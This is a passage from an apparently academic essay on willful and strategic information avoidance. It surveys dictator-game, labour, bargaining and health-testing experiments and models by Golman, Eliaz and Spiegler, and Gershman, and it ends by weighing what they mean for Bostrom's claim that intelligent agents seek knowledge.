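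But forcing a choice also reduces ignorance when people have no selfish choice to excuse. In Exley and Kessler's version with two strangers and no conflict between their interests, it reduced ignorance from 45 to 20 per cent. When the participant's own payment was involved, again without conflict, ignorance fell from 47 to 25 per cent. Ignorance fell by about half in these versions and by about two-thirds in the original game, so concern for image may account for some of the default effect. But much of the effect must come from people who would have looked if they had been asked directly.

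Someone who takes the $6 without really considering the button isn't avoiding information as Golman and colleagues define it. The widely quoted figure of 40 per cent is therefore best understood as the share who don't look, and the share who are avoiding information is probably much smaller. The fall in giving is real whatever the cause, because the recipient loses just as much when the dictator is careless.

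### The price of looking

Offering people a small payment to look can show how strongly they prefer ignorance. In the self-image example, someone in the first row would look if paid more than 1, and someone in the middle row if paid more than 0.5. Grossman and Hua report that people look more when information is cheaper and when being fair would cost them less. Some still stay ignorant even when it costs them money.

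A payment could persuade someone to look whether they had a mild wish not to know or just hadn't noticed the button, so the response to payment doesn't show whether image or inattention explains the avoidance. Most of the reluctance seems weak, as with Thornton's vouchers in Malawi. The people who still don't look when offered payment are better evidence that some truly want to be ignorant, though there are fewer of them.

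Exley and Kessler cite Serra-Garcia and Szech, who reproduced moral ignorance in a different kind of experiment and found that the content of the information affects how many people avoid it. Because content matters as well as price, a single rate of willful ignorance, or a single price at which it disappears, is unlikely to apply everywhere.

### Outside the simple game

Experiments since 2023 have added people who can inform the dictator or help keep her ignorant. Grossman and Hua describe one by Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in which advisers who knew the recipient's payment competed to be chosen by dictators. Dictators who didn't want to know sought out advisers who would keep quiet, so the advisers did little to reduce ignorance or increase giving. In an experiment by Mol and colleagues (2025), some third parties went along with a dictator's wish not to know, but most followed their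 own preference about whether to inform her.

In 2025, Grossman, Hua and two co-authors ran a version with third-party informers and again found that many people stayed ignorant. Asking about information and money on separate screens reduced ignorance substantially, even though people who did nothing still remained uninformed. Separating the screens had made almost no difference in Grossman's earlier work, and nobody seems to know why the results differ.

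In a large study of several societies, Molho and colleagues (2025) found willful ignorance well beyond the populations usually sampled. Exposing people to shame from others had no effect. This fits the idea that people who avoid the information are protecting their self-image more than their reputation, but the same result would be expected if many of them weren't paying attention.

Real cases usually mix self-image with more practical motives. Grossman and van der Weele mention the executives of Enron, the American energy company, who told the company's lawyers not to look into its accounting and later argued at trial that they should not be held responsible because they hadn't known of any fraud. The executives may have wanted to think well of themselves, but they also had a legal reason to know as little as possible. The legal reason is closer to the exception in Good's theorem for cases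 where other people react to what an agent knows.

Many people who eat meat would rather not hear how farms treat animals. Droz and colleagues (2025) tested whether eating meat causes people to avoid information about its harms. Grossman and Hua describe the results as mixed and note that the conclusions depend on details of the experimental design. A person who skips an article about farming may want to keep enjoying meat or avoid feeling guilty, or she may just want to read something else.

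## Ignorance chosen to steer one's own or another person's later choices

Strategic ignorance is choosing not to know something in order to influence one's own or another person's later choices. The person need not dread the fact or feel guilty about it. For example, a worker might not mind learning that her pay is low but still prefer to find out after the work is done, because knowing earlier would make her slack off.

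### Workers who did not ask what they earned

Huck, Szech and Wenner (2025), in *More effort with less pay*, gave people in a Berlin laboratory an hour to type strings of 60 random characters backwards. Each participant had an equal chance of earning 1 euro or 10 cents per correct string, and a string with any wrong character earned nothing. Participants could take a break to read a magazine at any time. In one condition, 95 people chose whether to learn their rate before starting or after finishing, and 30 of them (31.6 per cent) chose to wait. Inattention probably doesn't explain this choice, because everyone had to click one of two buttons, and none of the 30 seemed confused when they explained their decision afterwards.

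Other groups had no choice. One group of 48 learnt the rate at the start and another group of 48 had to wait until the end. The table shows the average number of correct strings.

| | Knew the rate was €0.10 | Knew the rate was €1 | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose whether to know | 17.7 | 25.5 | 30.0 |
| Had no choice | 20.7 | 26.2 | 28.0 |

People worked less when they knew the rate was low, so the information was useful to them. Someone who knew that a string earned 10 cents could save her effort and read the magazine. Yet those who chose not to know their rate did at least as well as those who knew they had the high rate. Their lead of 4.5 strings narrowly missed statistical significance.

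Diligent people may be more willing to work without knowing their pay, and they would have typed more anyway. Of the 65 people who asked for their rate, 49 said they wanted to adjust their effort to it. In the groups without a choice, people who had to stay ignorant solved 4.6 more strings on average than people who had to know, and selection can't explain that difference. Among people who could choose, the gap was 8.7 strings. Ignorance itself therefore seems to account for about half of that gap, and selection or chance for the rest. Huck and colleagues found no statistically significant selection effect, but with groups this small they could easily have missed a moderate one.

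It is less clear that ignorance left people better off. At an average of 55 cents a string, those who had to stay ignorant could expect to earn about €15.40, compared with €14.10 for those who had to know. But those who stayed ignorant typed nearly five more strings, and the extra €1.30 may not be worth that work to someone who hates the task.

The 30 people who declined gave two main reasons. Seven wanted to stay motivated by the hope of the higher rate, and eight wanted to avoid stress or pressure.

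### Present bias and the smoker

The wish to stay motivated suggests that some people don't trust themselves to work as hard later as they now think they should. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, model this kind of distrust in someone who can learn, for free, how much a pleasure will harm her later. They show that she may choose to stop learning if her preferences are inconsistent over time.

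Suppose smoking gives a woman 10 units of immediate pleasure and causes later harm of either 14 or 30 units, with equal probability. A week beforehand, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so she weighs them equally and plans not to smoke. On the day, she gives the later harm only half its weight.

| What she knows | Harm as she weighs it on the day | What she does | Result by her earlier plan |
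|---|---|---|---|
| Only the odds | 11 | Abstains | 0 |
| The harm is 14 | 7 | Smokes | −4 |
| The harm is 30 | 15 | Abstains | 0 |

If she doesn't know the harm, she expects it to be 22, and half of that is more than 10, so she doesn't smoke. If she learns that it is only 14, she smokes, which leaves her 4 worse off by her earlier plan. Finding out leaves her 2 worse off on average. Good's theorem doesn't apply to her because her later choices will not follow her present goals.

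The woman avoids the good news that smoking is less harmful than she thinks. Someone who dreads illness would be relieved to hear it, but she is better off not knowing because her exaggerated fear keeps her from smoking.

Ignorance helps her only under fairly narrow conditions. Her plan allows her to smoke if the harm is below 10, but on the day she will smoke if she expects anything below 20. Learning more can hurt her only if it might move her estimate from above 20 to between 10 and 20. If the possible harms were 6 and 38, she would still expect 22 and abstain, but learning that the harm was 6 would let her smoke with a gain of 4 by her own plan, so she should find out. She should also find out if she currently expects less than 20, because she will smoke anyway unless she learns something that changes her mind.

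On the day itself, however, she would like to look. If the harm turns out to be 14, smoking is worth 10 − 7 = 3 to her at that moment, so looking is worth 1.5 on average. A resolution to stay ignorant will fail if she can look without effort or expense just before lighting up.

Her choice to stay ignorant can survive if she faces the same choice every day, because she can't unlearn the answer. From today's point of view, each later day on which she knows the harm leaves her worse off by 1 on average, half of the 2 in the example. Two such days outweigh the 1.5 she would gain by looking today, provided she expects to stay ignorant on those days if she doesn't look now. If she knew which day was the last, she would look on that day. She would then gain nothing by holding back the day before, so she would look then too, and so on back to the first day. Carrillo and Mariotti similarly treat a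 person as a series of selves who can't bind each other on whether to smoke or whether to learn.

In a review of such models, Brocas and Carrillo (2000) note that strategic ignorance should leave people with systematically biased views of what they stand to gain. In the example, a woman who overestimates the harm may stop learning and never correct her mistake, while one who underestimates it has no reason to stop, so her mistake is less likely to last.

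### Confidence and motivation

Bad news about one's own ability can be harmful in the same way as good news about smoking, because it makes giving up on a task look more reasonable. Tirole and Bénabou argue in *Self-Confidence* (2000, revised version published in 2002) that a person who tends to give up too easily has a reason to maintain her confidence.

Suppose a student can do a project that takes 10 units of effort on the day and brings her 30 units of benefit later if it succeeds. When she plans ahead, she considers it worth doing if her chance of success is above one third. On the day, she gives the later benefit half weight, so she will do it only if her chance is above two thirds. She thinks her chance is either 0.5 or 0.9, depending on her talent, and considers both equally likely. Her average of 0.7 is just enough to keep her working.

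A free test of her talent can only hurt her. If it shows a 0.9 chance of success, she works, as she would have without the test. If it shows a 0.5 chance, she gives up a project that was worth 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 by her earlier plan, so the test lowers her payoff by 2.5 on average.

The same weakness of will leads a less confident student to seek out the test rather than avoid it. She thinks her chance is either 0.5 or 0.8, which averages 0.65, so she gives up unless she learns something encouraging. If the test shows 0.8, she works and gains 14, which makes the test worth 7 on average.

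Tirole and Bénabou extend the argument to memory. If people remember their successes better than their failures, they will overrate themselves, and this may help them persevere. But someone who knows that she tends to forget her failures has reason to distrust a record that looks good, and someone who fools herself completely may persist with a project she ought to drop.

Information can also affect how well a person performs, apart from whether she tries. Golman and colleagues suggest that a student with performance anxiety might do worse in an exam after learning that she did poorly on a practice test. The theorem fails here for a different reason, because learning the result can itself change how well she performs.

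### Self-control or optimism?

These models could explain why some of the Berlin workers declined to learn their rate. A worker who expects to slack off at 10 cents might prefer to work for an unknown rate that averages 55 cents. But in these models she still judges the odds correctly, so she should work about as hard as someone who earns 55 cents for certain, or a little less if she dislikes risk.

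Huck and colleagues tested this with 47 people who knew they would earn exactly 55 cents a string. These participants solved 24.7 strings on average, compared with 28.8 for everyone who worked without knowing the rate. Huck and colleagues conclude that the uninformed workers were too optimistic about their pay, as in Brunnermeier and Parker's model of people who enjoy looking forward to good things. If this explanation is right, two conditions of the theorem fail, because the workers care about their beliefs and hold inaccurate ones.

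However, optimism can't be the whole explanation. The uninformed workers did slightly better than people who knew they would earn 1 euro, and even the most optimistic worker could only be certain of earning that much. Huck and colleagues suggest that high pay makes some people nervous and error-prone, so people perform best when they are moderately hopeful about their pay. When they later paid a new group 80 cents for certain, it solved 27.9 strings, close to the uninformed workers' figure. This is only weak confirmation, because the researchers chose 80 cents after seeing the earlier results and never asked any workers what rate they expected.

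Uncertainty might also motivate people in itself. Huck and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and others in which people worked harder for an uncertain reward of $1 or $2 than for a certain $2. They doubt that the excitement of uncertainty explains their own result, since they paid much more and excitement played little part in participants' explanations. But excitement would explain the high output without assuming that participants held false beliefs. The experiment is good evidence that ignorance can make people work harder, but much weaker evidence about why.

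### Protecting a choice from the facts

People can also use ignorance to give in to a temptation, not only to resist one as the smoker does. *Strategic ignorance of health risk* describes two studies that explain avoiding calorie information as a way to enjoy a tasty but fattening meal. It also cites Thunström (2019), who found that people with low self-control around food react more negatively to calorie information and would pay less for a hypothetical meal that came with it.

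In *Closing Your Eyes to Follow Your Heart* (2018), Kaitlin Woolley and Jane Risen tested whether people avoid information to protect a decision as well as their feelings. Some participants avoided learning how many calories were in a tempting dessert, and others avoided learning how much a boring task paid when a more enjoyable one was available. People who preferred not to know still used the information when the researchers provided it, so it evidently mattered to them.

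In further studies, participants could accept a bet that a likeable student would do badly, or that a hurricane would hit a poor country. They could win money but not lose any, though most people find profiting from such things unpleasant. Participants could find out how much they stood to win. The more they disliked the bet, the more likely they were to avoid this information, and they were more likely to avoid it before deciding than afterwards.

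The difference in timing is the most informative result, since the amount is useful only before the decision. Someone who just wanted to avoid regret would have a reason to stay ignorant even after turning the bet down. More avoidance beforehand suggests that people feared the amount would change their minds. Concern with self-image, as in the dictator games, could also play a part, since knowingly naming a price at which one would bet on a hurricane may be uncomfortable.

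The diner and the smoker both expect the facts to lead them to a choice they don't now want, so the same condition of the theorem fails for both. But ignorance supports the smoker's plan, though probably not the diner's.

### Ignorance as a bargaining position

Ignorance can also change what other people do. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that negotiators may gain by not knowing something, as long as the other side knows they are ignorant of it. *Deliberately Ignoring Inequality to Avoid Rejecting Unfair Offers* gives the example of union leaders who avoid meeting their members during a strike. If the leaders don't know whether the members would accept less, the employer can't press them to settle on that basis and has to improve the offer to end the strike.

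*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) illustrates this with a bargaining experiment in Copenhagen. Pairs of players bargained over 100 points, worth about $3.60. Player A demanded a number of points, then player B did the same. If the demands added up to 100 or less, both players got what they had demanded. Otherwise, both got nothing.

If B sees A's demand before making her own, A can ask for 99, because B does better to accept 1 point than to get nothing. If B commits to not looking, she can't adjust to a greedy demand, so A has to guess what she will ask for, and the obvious guess is 50. Refusing to look therefore protects B only if A knows about it. If A doesn't know, he will demand the same amount either way, and B might as well see it.

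Each participant played 15 rounds, with partners matched at random each time. The table shows how often B refused to look and how many points she earned on average.

| | B refused to look | Earnings after refusing | Earnings after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knew whether B had refused | 71% | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| A did not know | 18% | 21.4 | 33.7 |
| B decided after A's demand | 11% | 25.9 | 34.6 |

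When A knew that B had refused to look at his demand, he asked for 50 points about nine times out of ten, and B earned 15 points more than when she looked. A averaged 46 points either way, because the equal split led to fewer breakdowns. Players who looked often turned down greedy demands out of a sense of fairness. In a version where B always saw the demand, about 70 per cent of B players asked for too much when A demanded 80, which left both with nothing.

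This is strong evidence that ignorance can benefit a player when the other player knows about it, since the same refusal was costly when A did not know. It is weaker evidence that people understand this from the start, because fewer than 40 per cent of B players refused to look in the first round, and the figure passed 85 per cent only after most of the session. Poulsen and Roos found that players learnt partly from how much they had earned by refusing in earlier rounds.

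This case does not meet the theorem's condition that no one reacts to what the agent knows. B cares only about her earnings, and she can prefer ignorance without distorted beliefs or weakness of will.

But people may resent ignorance that looks like an excuse. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, adapted the dictator game with a hidden payment so that the recipient could reject the offer, leaving both players with nothing. The proposer got €6 from option A and €4 from option B. The recipient got €1 from A and €5 from B when the players' interests conflicted, and €5 from A and €1 from B when they aligned. The recipient always knew which case applied.

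When the experimenters told the proposer that interests conflicted, 11 of 16 recipients were willing to accept option A. When they kept the proposer ignorant, 15 of 16 were willing to, presumably because recipients couldn't blame him for the bad offer. Across both cases, ignorant proposers earned €5.69 on average and informed ones €5.19.

When proposers could choose whether to stay ignorant, 24 per cent did. Recipients who knew that a proposer had chosen ignorance accepted option A in 7 of 12 cases, compared with 14 of 35 when the proposer had looked. This difference could be due to chance, and proposers who openly chose ignorance did not earn significantly more.

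In another version, proposers who tried to look failed half the time, so recipients couldn't tell whether an ignorant proposer had wanted to know. Recipients accepted option A in 21 of 31 cases when the proposer was ignorant and in 8 of 20 when he was informed. Ignorant proposers earned €5.20 on average, compared with €4.83 for informed ones, a statistically significant difference. Ignorance seems to work better here when the other side can't be sure it was deliberate, because the proposers needed to avoid blame for making a greedy demand. In Copenhagen it worked only when the refusal was public, because the players needed to show that they couldn't adjust to such a demand.

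Ignorance can also make a negotiator easier to exploit. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite an experiment by Roth and Murnighan (1982) in which people made lower offers to opponents who did not know how much money there was to share. Those opponents could not tell that an offer was low.

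## What the cases share and how avoidance differs from curiosity

The people in these cases turn down very different information, from a savings account balance to another player's demand. The table compares how they could have used it, what they kept by not having it, and which condition of Good's theorem fails for them.

| What people avoid | What they could use it for | What ignorance protects | Condition that fails | Response to price |
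|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance after a market fall | Trading and spending | Mood | Goals are about outcomes only | No direct measure |
| Huntington's result | Plans for work, money and children | Hope | Goals are about outcomes only; updating is correct | Unclear, though only 20 per cent call cost important |
| HIV or herpes result | Treatment, protecting partners | Peace of mind, privacy | Goals are about outcomes only | Strong for HIV; a minority give up $10 to avoid a herpes result |
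| A recipient's payment | Choosing the fairer split | Self-image | Goals are about outcomes only | Mostly strong; a few pay to stay ignorant |
| A pay rate | Deciding how hard to work | Motivation | Later choices follow present goals, or goals are about outcomes only | No direct measure |
| Another player's demand | Adjusting one's own demand | A bargaining position | No one reacts to what the agent knows | Players refuse more as they learn that it pays |

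The condition that fails most often is the one requiring an agent's goals to concern only outcomes. In the first four rows, people avoid a fact at least partly because of how it would feel to believe it or dwell on it. The bargainer is the clearest exception because she has no feelings about the demand.

Estimates of how common avoidance is depend heavily on how researchers measure it. More than 75 per cent of people at risk of Huntington's don't take the test, about 40 per cent of participants in dictator games don't look at the hidden payment, 32 per cent of the Berlin workers put off learning their rate, and 12 to 16 per cent of people in the herpes experiment, depending on the sample, paid to avoid the type 2 test. The highest figures include everyone who did nothing, for whatever reason, while the lowest counts only people who gave up $10, so the gap doesn't show that people dread a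 Huntington's result several times as much as a herpes result.

Everyone in the table except the bargainer avoids a fact that might be unwelcome. But most of these facts might instead be welcome, and people often take trouble to learn things that make no practical difference to them.

### Wanting facts that change nothing

The reasoning behind Good's theorem implies that nobody should give anything up for information that cannot change a decision. Golman and colleagues note that people do pay for apparently useless information, citing Eliaz and Schotter (2010), among others. One explanation is that people like to feel confident in a choice they are about to make, even if the information can't improve it.

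Pigeons will give up half their food for information they can't use. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes an experiment by Kendall (1974) in which pigeons chose between two options. One always delivered food, after a white light. The other delivered food half the time, with a green light beforehand if food was coming and a red light if it wasn't. The pigeons preferred the uncertain option. When the coloured lights no longer predicted whether food was coming, they strongly preferred the certain option, so they weren't simply attracted to gambling.

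Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) studied a similar preference in monkeys by recording from dopamine neurons, which many researchers think respond when rewards are better or worse than expected. The neurons became more active in response to informative cues and less active in response to uninformative ones. The size of the difference predicted how much the animal preferred informative cues, but the experiment doesn't show that the neurons caused the preference. There is less evidence that animals avoid information. Golman and colleagues mention the possibility only in a footnote citing a 1973 paper.

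Curiosity and avoidance need a common explanation because they occur in the same situations. In the herpes experiment, some participants paid to get a test and others paid to avoid it. An investor who ignores her account in a bad week may check it on both days of a good weekend. A model needs both dread and curiosity to explain her behavior, but including both doesn't help much unless the model also predicts which will be stronger.

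### Why dread alone predicts too much avoidance

The patient in the earlier medical example feels distress of D × p², where p is the probability she assigns to being ill. If there is no treatment, a perfect test can affect only her feelings.

| Probability of illness | Distress without the test | Average distress after the test | Emotional cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01D | 0.10D | 0.09D |
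| 0.5 | 0.25D | 0.50D | 0.25D |
| 0.9 | 0.81D | 0.90D | 0.09D |

People seem to avoid information mostly when they expect bad news. The formula for emotional harm, D × p(1 − p), does not predict this. It is positive for every probability between 0 and 1 and has the same value at 0.1 as at 0.9, so it implies that a woman who is almost sure she is healthy should avoid the test as strongly as one who is almost sure she is ill.

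Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, showed that the difficulty isn't limited to p². They considered anyone who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the test that will make her feel best on average, however her feelings depend on her beliefs. She dislikes information at every prior if a graph of her well-being against probability bulges upwards throughout, and likes it at every prior if the graph sags throughout.

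They proved a more general result for graphs that do some of each. If someone who is nearly certain of one answer prefers a perfect test to every alternative, including no test, then she must prefer it whatever her prior. Likewise, if she likes the perfect test least when she is nearly certain, she must like it least whatever her prior. The model therefore cannot describe a patient who likes full information best when she is confident of being healthy and least when she is confident of being ill.

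This does not rule out taking the perfect test at one prior and refusing it at another. If treatment is available at the earlier price of 10 and D is 50, the patient takes the perfect test when her prior is 0.05 and refuses it when her prior is 0.5. This is possible because the perfect test is not her first choice even at 0.05. It leaves her with an average loss of 3, compared with 5.1 if she has no test. A vaguer test that catches every ill person but also flags 3.5 per cent of healthy people would lower her average loss to 2.3, because a flagged patient would still have a 40 per cent chance of being healthy.

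The proof relies on vague tests of this kind. If the patient finds some middling probability more comfortable than a corresponding mixture of good and bad certainties, then even when she is hopeful she will prefer a test that might leave her at that probability. The model can therefore reproduce a person who accepts a perfect test when hopeful and refuses it when fearful, but only if she also wants a vaguer test when hopeful. The difference in this example comes from the treatment, without which she would refuse the perfect test whether she was hopeful or fearful.

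Another consequence is that a person's choices between tests cannot reveal which result she hopes for. The patient's well-being is −Dp², which falls as illness becomes more likely. Suppose another woman's well-being is 2Dp − Dp², which rises as the same condition becomes more likely. A perfect test lowers both women's well-being by D × p(1 − p) on average, and they make identical choices between tests. The extra 2Dp has no effect because a person's probability after a test will, on average, equal her probability now.

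Eliaz and Spiegler apply a similar point to a doctoral student choosing a supervisor. A lenient supervisor praises all good theses and some bad ones, an honest one always gives the right verdict, and a tough one criticises all bad theses and some good ones. They prove that their model can't make a student consistently prefer lenient to honest and honest to tough across a range of starting beliefs, although that ranking seems natural for an anxious student. The lenient supervisor gives praise more often, but a student who reasons by Bayes' rule takes less comfort from it.

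### Do people avoid the news they expect to be bad?

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied how people learn about their own intelligence and looks. Participants took an IQ test or had other participants rate their attractiveness. They then received private feedback that hinted at their result, and they could choose whether to learn the full result. As Golman and colleagues describe it, people whose hints were worse than they expected were less likely to want the full result, and some paid to avoid it.

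Eil and Rao also included a neutral version, with information participants didn't care about. In that version, whether the early feedback was high or low didn't affect whether people wanted more. It is therefore unlikely that people lose interest in any subject after a low number. But the hints reflected real scores and ratings, so people who got bad hints may have differed from the others in ways besides what they expected to hear.

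*Protecting the Ego*, another experiment on intelligence, asked participants how likely they were to be in the top half of a group, ranked by an IQ test for some and by a random number for others. Its results suggest a slightly different motive, that people avoid information because it might lower their opinion of themselves. People with low expectations aren't necessarily the most eager to avoid it, because their opinion of themselves has less room to fall.

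Eliaz and Spiegler accept that people avoid information out of fear, and they consider three ways of changing the model to allow for it. Researchers could give up the assumption that people maximise average well-being, but it isn't clear what should replace it. They could let a person's feelings depend on her prior as well as her new belief, but then they couldn't tell from her choices between tests which prior would make her feel better, and every prior is the result of earlier learning. Eliaz and Spiegler prefer the third option, which is to give up the assumption that people follow Bayes' rule.

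There is some evidence for this. Eil and Rao found that participants followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news they were far less predictable and did not weight the feedback properly. Golman and colleagues cite an experiment by Peysakhovich and Karmarkar (2015) in which participants bid for a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn of 100. Participants knew the minimum and maximum possible number of red balls. They offered more when the researchers raised the minimum, but no less when the researchers lowered the maximum. Results in the wider literature are mixed, though, on whether people learn more readily from good news than from bad.

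Eliaz and Spiegler's proof does not apply to the model of optimistic beliefs that Oster and her co-authors used for Huntington's disease, because an untested person in that model can choose what to believe. The model is harder to apply to Eil and Rao's participants, who had already received some bad news and still had to decide whether to hear more.

### Paying attention to a question

Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, keep Bayes' rule and average well-being, but assume that a belief affects how someone feels only to the extent that she is paying attention to it. News both changes her belief and makes her pay more attention. The 2009 model of investors used a similar idea, but the newer theory applies it to any question and adds curiosity.

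An information gap, in their terms, is a question that someone is aware of but can't answer with certainty. She gives it more attention if it is important, meaning that her well-being depends heavily on the answer, even if she can do nothing about it. The same is true if it is salient, meaning that her situation brings it to mind, as when a colleague has just received the same kind of feedback. Surprising news also attracts her attention, but this effect fades as she gets used to the news.

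In a simplified version with one question, a person who gives the question attention w has well-being of w × (v − H). Here v is how pleasant the possible answers are on average, and H is her uncertainty, which she dislikes. When there are two possible answers, H is 0 if she knows which is right and 1 if she considers them equally likely. Finding out reduces H to 0 and raises her attention from w₀ to w₁, so on average she gains

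w₀H + (w₁ − w₀)v

The term w₀H represents curiosity, the benefit of settling a question that is already on her mind. It cannot be negative. The other term comes from thinking more about the subject, which is pleasant if v is positive and unpleasant if v is negative. Golman and colleagues call this term motivated attention. If the information is also useful, the total includes the value of better decisions.

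Suppose each unit of attention the patient gives to her belief about her health adds 2 to her well-being if she believes she is healthy and subtracts 2 if she believes she is ill. Suppose also that a test result raises her attention from 1 unit to 3.

| Probability of illness | Curiosity | Effect of extra attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −3.2 | −2.7 |

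She is equally uncertain, and so equally curious, at probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, but she wants the test at 0.1 and refuses it at 0.9. Distress equal to D × p² could not produce this pattern.

However, this result depends on how attention responds to news. In the table, either test result raises her attention by the same amount, but in the full theory a less expected result is more surprising and raises it more. A hopeful patient would then hardly notice an all-clear but would think a great deal about a diagnosis. If the extra attention equaled the surprise, measured on the same scale as H, the test would be worth about 0.1 to her when her risk was 0.1 and about 0.9 when her risk was 0.9, so she would want it more when she expected to be ill.

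The theory is therefore most convincing as a reply to Eliaz and Spiegler when the likely answers are all good or all bad. Golman and colleagues use the example of an employee deciding whether to read her evaluation. She will enjoy reading it if she is unsure whether it is the best in the office or merely excellent, but not if she is unsure whether she has failed on one criterion or several. Eil and Rao's participants may have been in a similar position, since those who had received a bad hint about their looks had mostly unflattering possibilities left.

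### Testing the attention theory

Golman and colleagues tested the theory in five online experiments with 2,361 people in total. The information had no practical use, and getting it took time and effort. In the two experiments that used picture puzzles, participants who wanted a solution had to click a button repeatedly without knowing how many clicks it would take. The number of clicks showed how much effort they were willing to make for the answer, although the delay may also have frustrated them.

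In one experiment, 838 people could earn $2 by solving three bonus puzzles. Only 20 per cent of people had solved the last one in a trial run. For about half the participants, the other two were easy, so failing the last one usually lost them the bonus. For the rest, the other two were also difficult, so failing the last one rarely decided whether they got the bonus. Everyone worked on the same five puzzles, because each group practised on the two that counted towards the other group's bonus.

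Participants already knew they had lost the bonus when they got the chance to see the solution, but they wanted to see it more when that one puzzle had kept them from winning. Someone who valued information only for making decisions would have wanted the solution equally little in both groups.

In a smaller experiment with 157 people, participants wanted the solution more if they could ask for it at once than if they had to wait until the next day. This fits the idea that people are more curious about a question when it is fresh in their minds. Theories that depend only on probabilities can't explain the result, because people knew no more about the answer a day later. But the people who waited had also just answered a set of unrelated trivia questions and may have been tired.

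The other three experiments were about people's own test scores, which could flatter or disappoint them. Importance and delay had the same effects as with the puzzles. The 498 participants in the last experiment wanted their scores more after an easy test than after a hard one. This result bears most directly on Eliaz and Spiegler's objection, because the researchers controlled who had reason to expect bad news. It shows that people will make less effort to hear bad news, but not that they would pay to avoid hearing it.

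The theory can also account for the investors in Sicherman's sample who looked less after ordinary market falls but more after very large ones. A crash makes the state of one's savings more important and harder to ignore, which increases curiosity. But it also makes bad news more likely, which discourages looking. The theory doesn't predict which effect will be larger, so it is hard to test against these investors' behaviour.

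### Seeking results that are better than expected

Gershman offers a different explanation, drawn from his work on how people and artificial systems might choose their own goals. He uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent estimates how much reward it will get from its present situation onwards. When things turn out better or worse than estimated, it uses the difference, called a prediction error, to correct the estimate.

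An ordinary agent of this kind tries to get as much reward as possible. Gershman's agent tries to make the total of its future prediction errors as high as possible, so it seeks results that are better than it expects. Suppose it starts a task with an estimate of 8, lowers the estimate to 5 halfway through, and finally gets a reward of 6. Its prediction errors are −3 and +1, which add up to −2. The halfway estimate has cancelled out, leaving the reward minus the starting estimate, 6 − 8. The same thing happens over any number of steps, so the agent maximises

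U = V − V̂

where V is the reward it will get on average and V̂ is its estimate at the start. Once the agent has mastered a goal, V̂ equals V and it has no further reason to pursue that goal, so it moves on to something it can't yet do. Gershman cites a gambling experiment by Rutledge and others (2014) in which people's happiness from moment to moment depended strongly on their recent prediction errors. This supports the idea that people value pleasant surprises in themselves.

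If the agent's estimate is too high, U is negative and the truth will disappoint it, so Gershman concludes that it will tend to avoid information that might correct the estimate. An agent whose estimate is too low will seek that information, because the truth will be a pleasant surprise. The same should hold for people who are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The formula for U doesn't establish this by itself, because looking at something useless leaves V unchanged and the starting estimate is the same whether or not the agent looks. Gershman adds that one can think of the agent as giving less weight to later prediction errors, so it puts off disappointments and brings pleasant surprises forward. If it gives each step 10 per cent less weight than the one before, a disappointment of 4 counts as 4 now but only about 1.4 if it comes ten steps later.

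Gershman supposes that Kendall's pigeons underestimated the reward. A delay between the light and the food makes the size of the reward harder to judge, and a learner that is unsure of a measurement relies more on its prior expectation. If that expectation is low, the learner will underestimate the reward, and the green light will be better news than it expected. This fits the finding that animals mainly choose the worse option when the delay is long. But the pessimism is a hypothesis that Gershman introduces to explain the choice.

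He also points to people at risk of Huntington's, who underestimate their risk and avoid the test. Their behaviour as a group fits his account, but the differences between them fit it less well. Participants in PHAROS with strong signs of the disease underestimated their risk the most, so they stood to be the most disappointed. Yet they were more likely to take the test than people with no signs. The attention theory has a similar problem, because these participants also had the most reason to expect bad news. Both accounts could explain the finding if the result had become more useful to these participants. On the attention theory, symptoms may also have made the question harder to forget.

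Gershman's explanation resembles the solution that Eliaz and Spiegler preferred. An agent that used everything it knew would not expect to be disappointed on average, since it would already have lowered its estimate. Gershman's agent avoids the truth only if it anticipates a disappointment that its estimate doesn't yet reflect. A person may well keep up a hopeful belief while sensing that a test would end it, but the model doesn't explain how she comes to do this.

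The two theories make different predictions about someone who correctly expects bad news. An investor who has accurately worked out how much she has lost has no disappointment ahead, so Gershman's model gives her no reason to avoid her account. The attention theory predicts that she will avoid it, because looking would make her think about the loss. The double logins on good weekends also fit a wish to dwell on good news better than a wish for pleasant surprises, since nothing on Sunday's screen can be better than expected. Gershman's model makes no obvious prediction about puzzles, because the solution brings no reward.

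Gershman leaves experiments on people to future work, so the support for his account comes from findings that predate it. An experiment could compare his account with the attention theory by telling some participants how people like them usually score on a test, so that they had accurate but low expectations, and leaving others too hopeful. Gershman's model predicts that the hopeful group would avoid their scores more, while the attention theory predicts that the group with low expectations would.

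## Whether avoidance refutes the claim about knowledge

People sometimes refuse knowledge they could use. Whether this counts against the idea that intelligent agents pursue knowledge depends on which of three claims one means.

- The universal claim: every intelligent agent seeks all the useful knowledge it can get.
- The majority claim: most intelligent agents seek most of the knowledge that would be useful to them.
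- The usefulness claim: knowledge is useful for most goals, whether or not agents seek it.

A single case can refute the claim that every agent seeks knowledge, and the people who paid to avoid a useful herpes test result provide several. But Bostrom expects only that many agents will value many kinds of information, not that every agent will seek knowledge. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Sharadin criticizes Bostrom's thesis but accepts that one possible goal that doesn't fit it is not enough to refute it.

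Testing the majority claim would require counting how often agents seek useful knowledge and how often they refuse it. The experiments on avoidance can't provide that count, because researchers mostly chose situations in which they expected people to avoid information. Golman and colleagues think that active avoidance accounts for only a small fraction of people's failures to collect helpful information. Humans are also only one kind of agent, so even an exact count for people would be weak evidence about agents in general.

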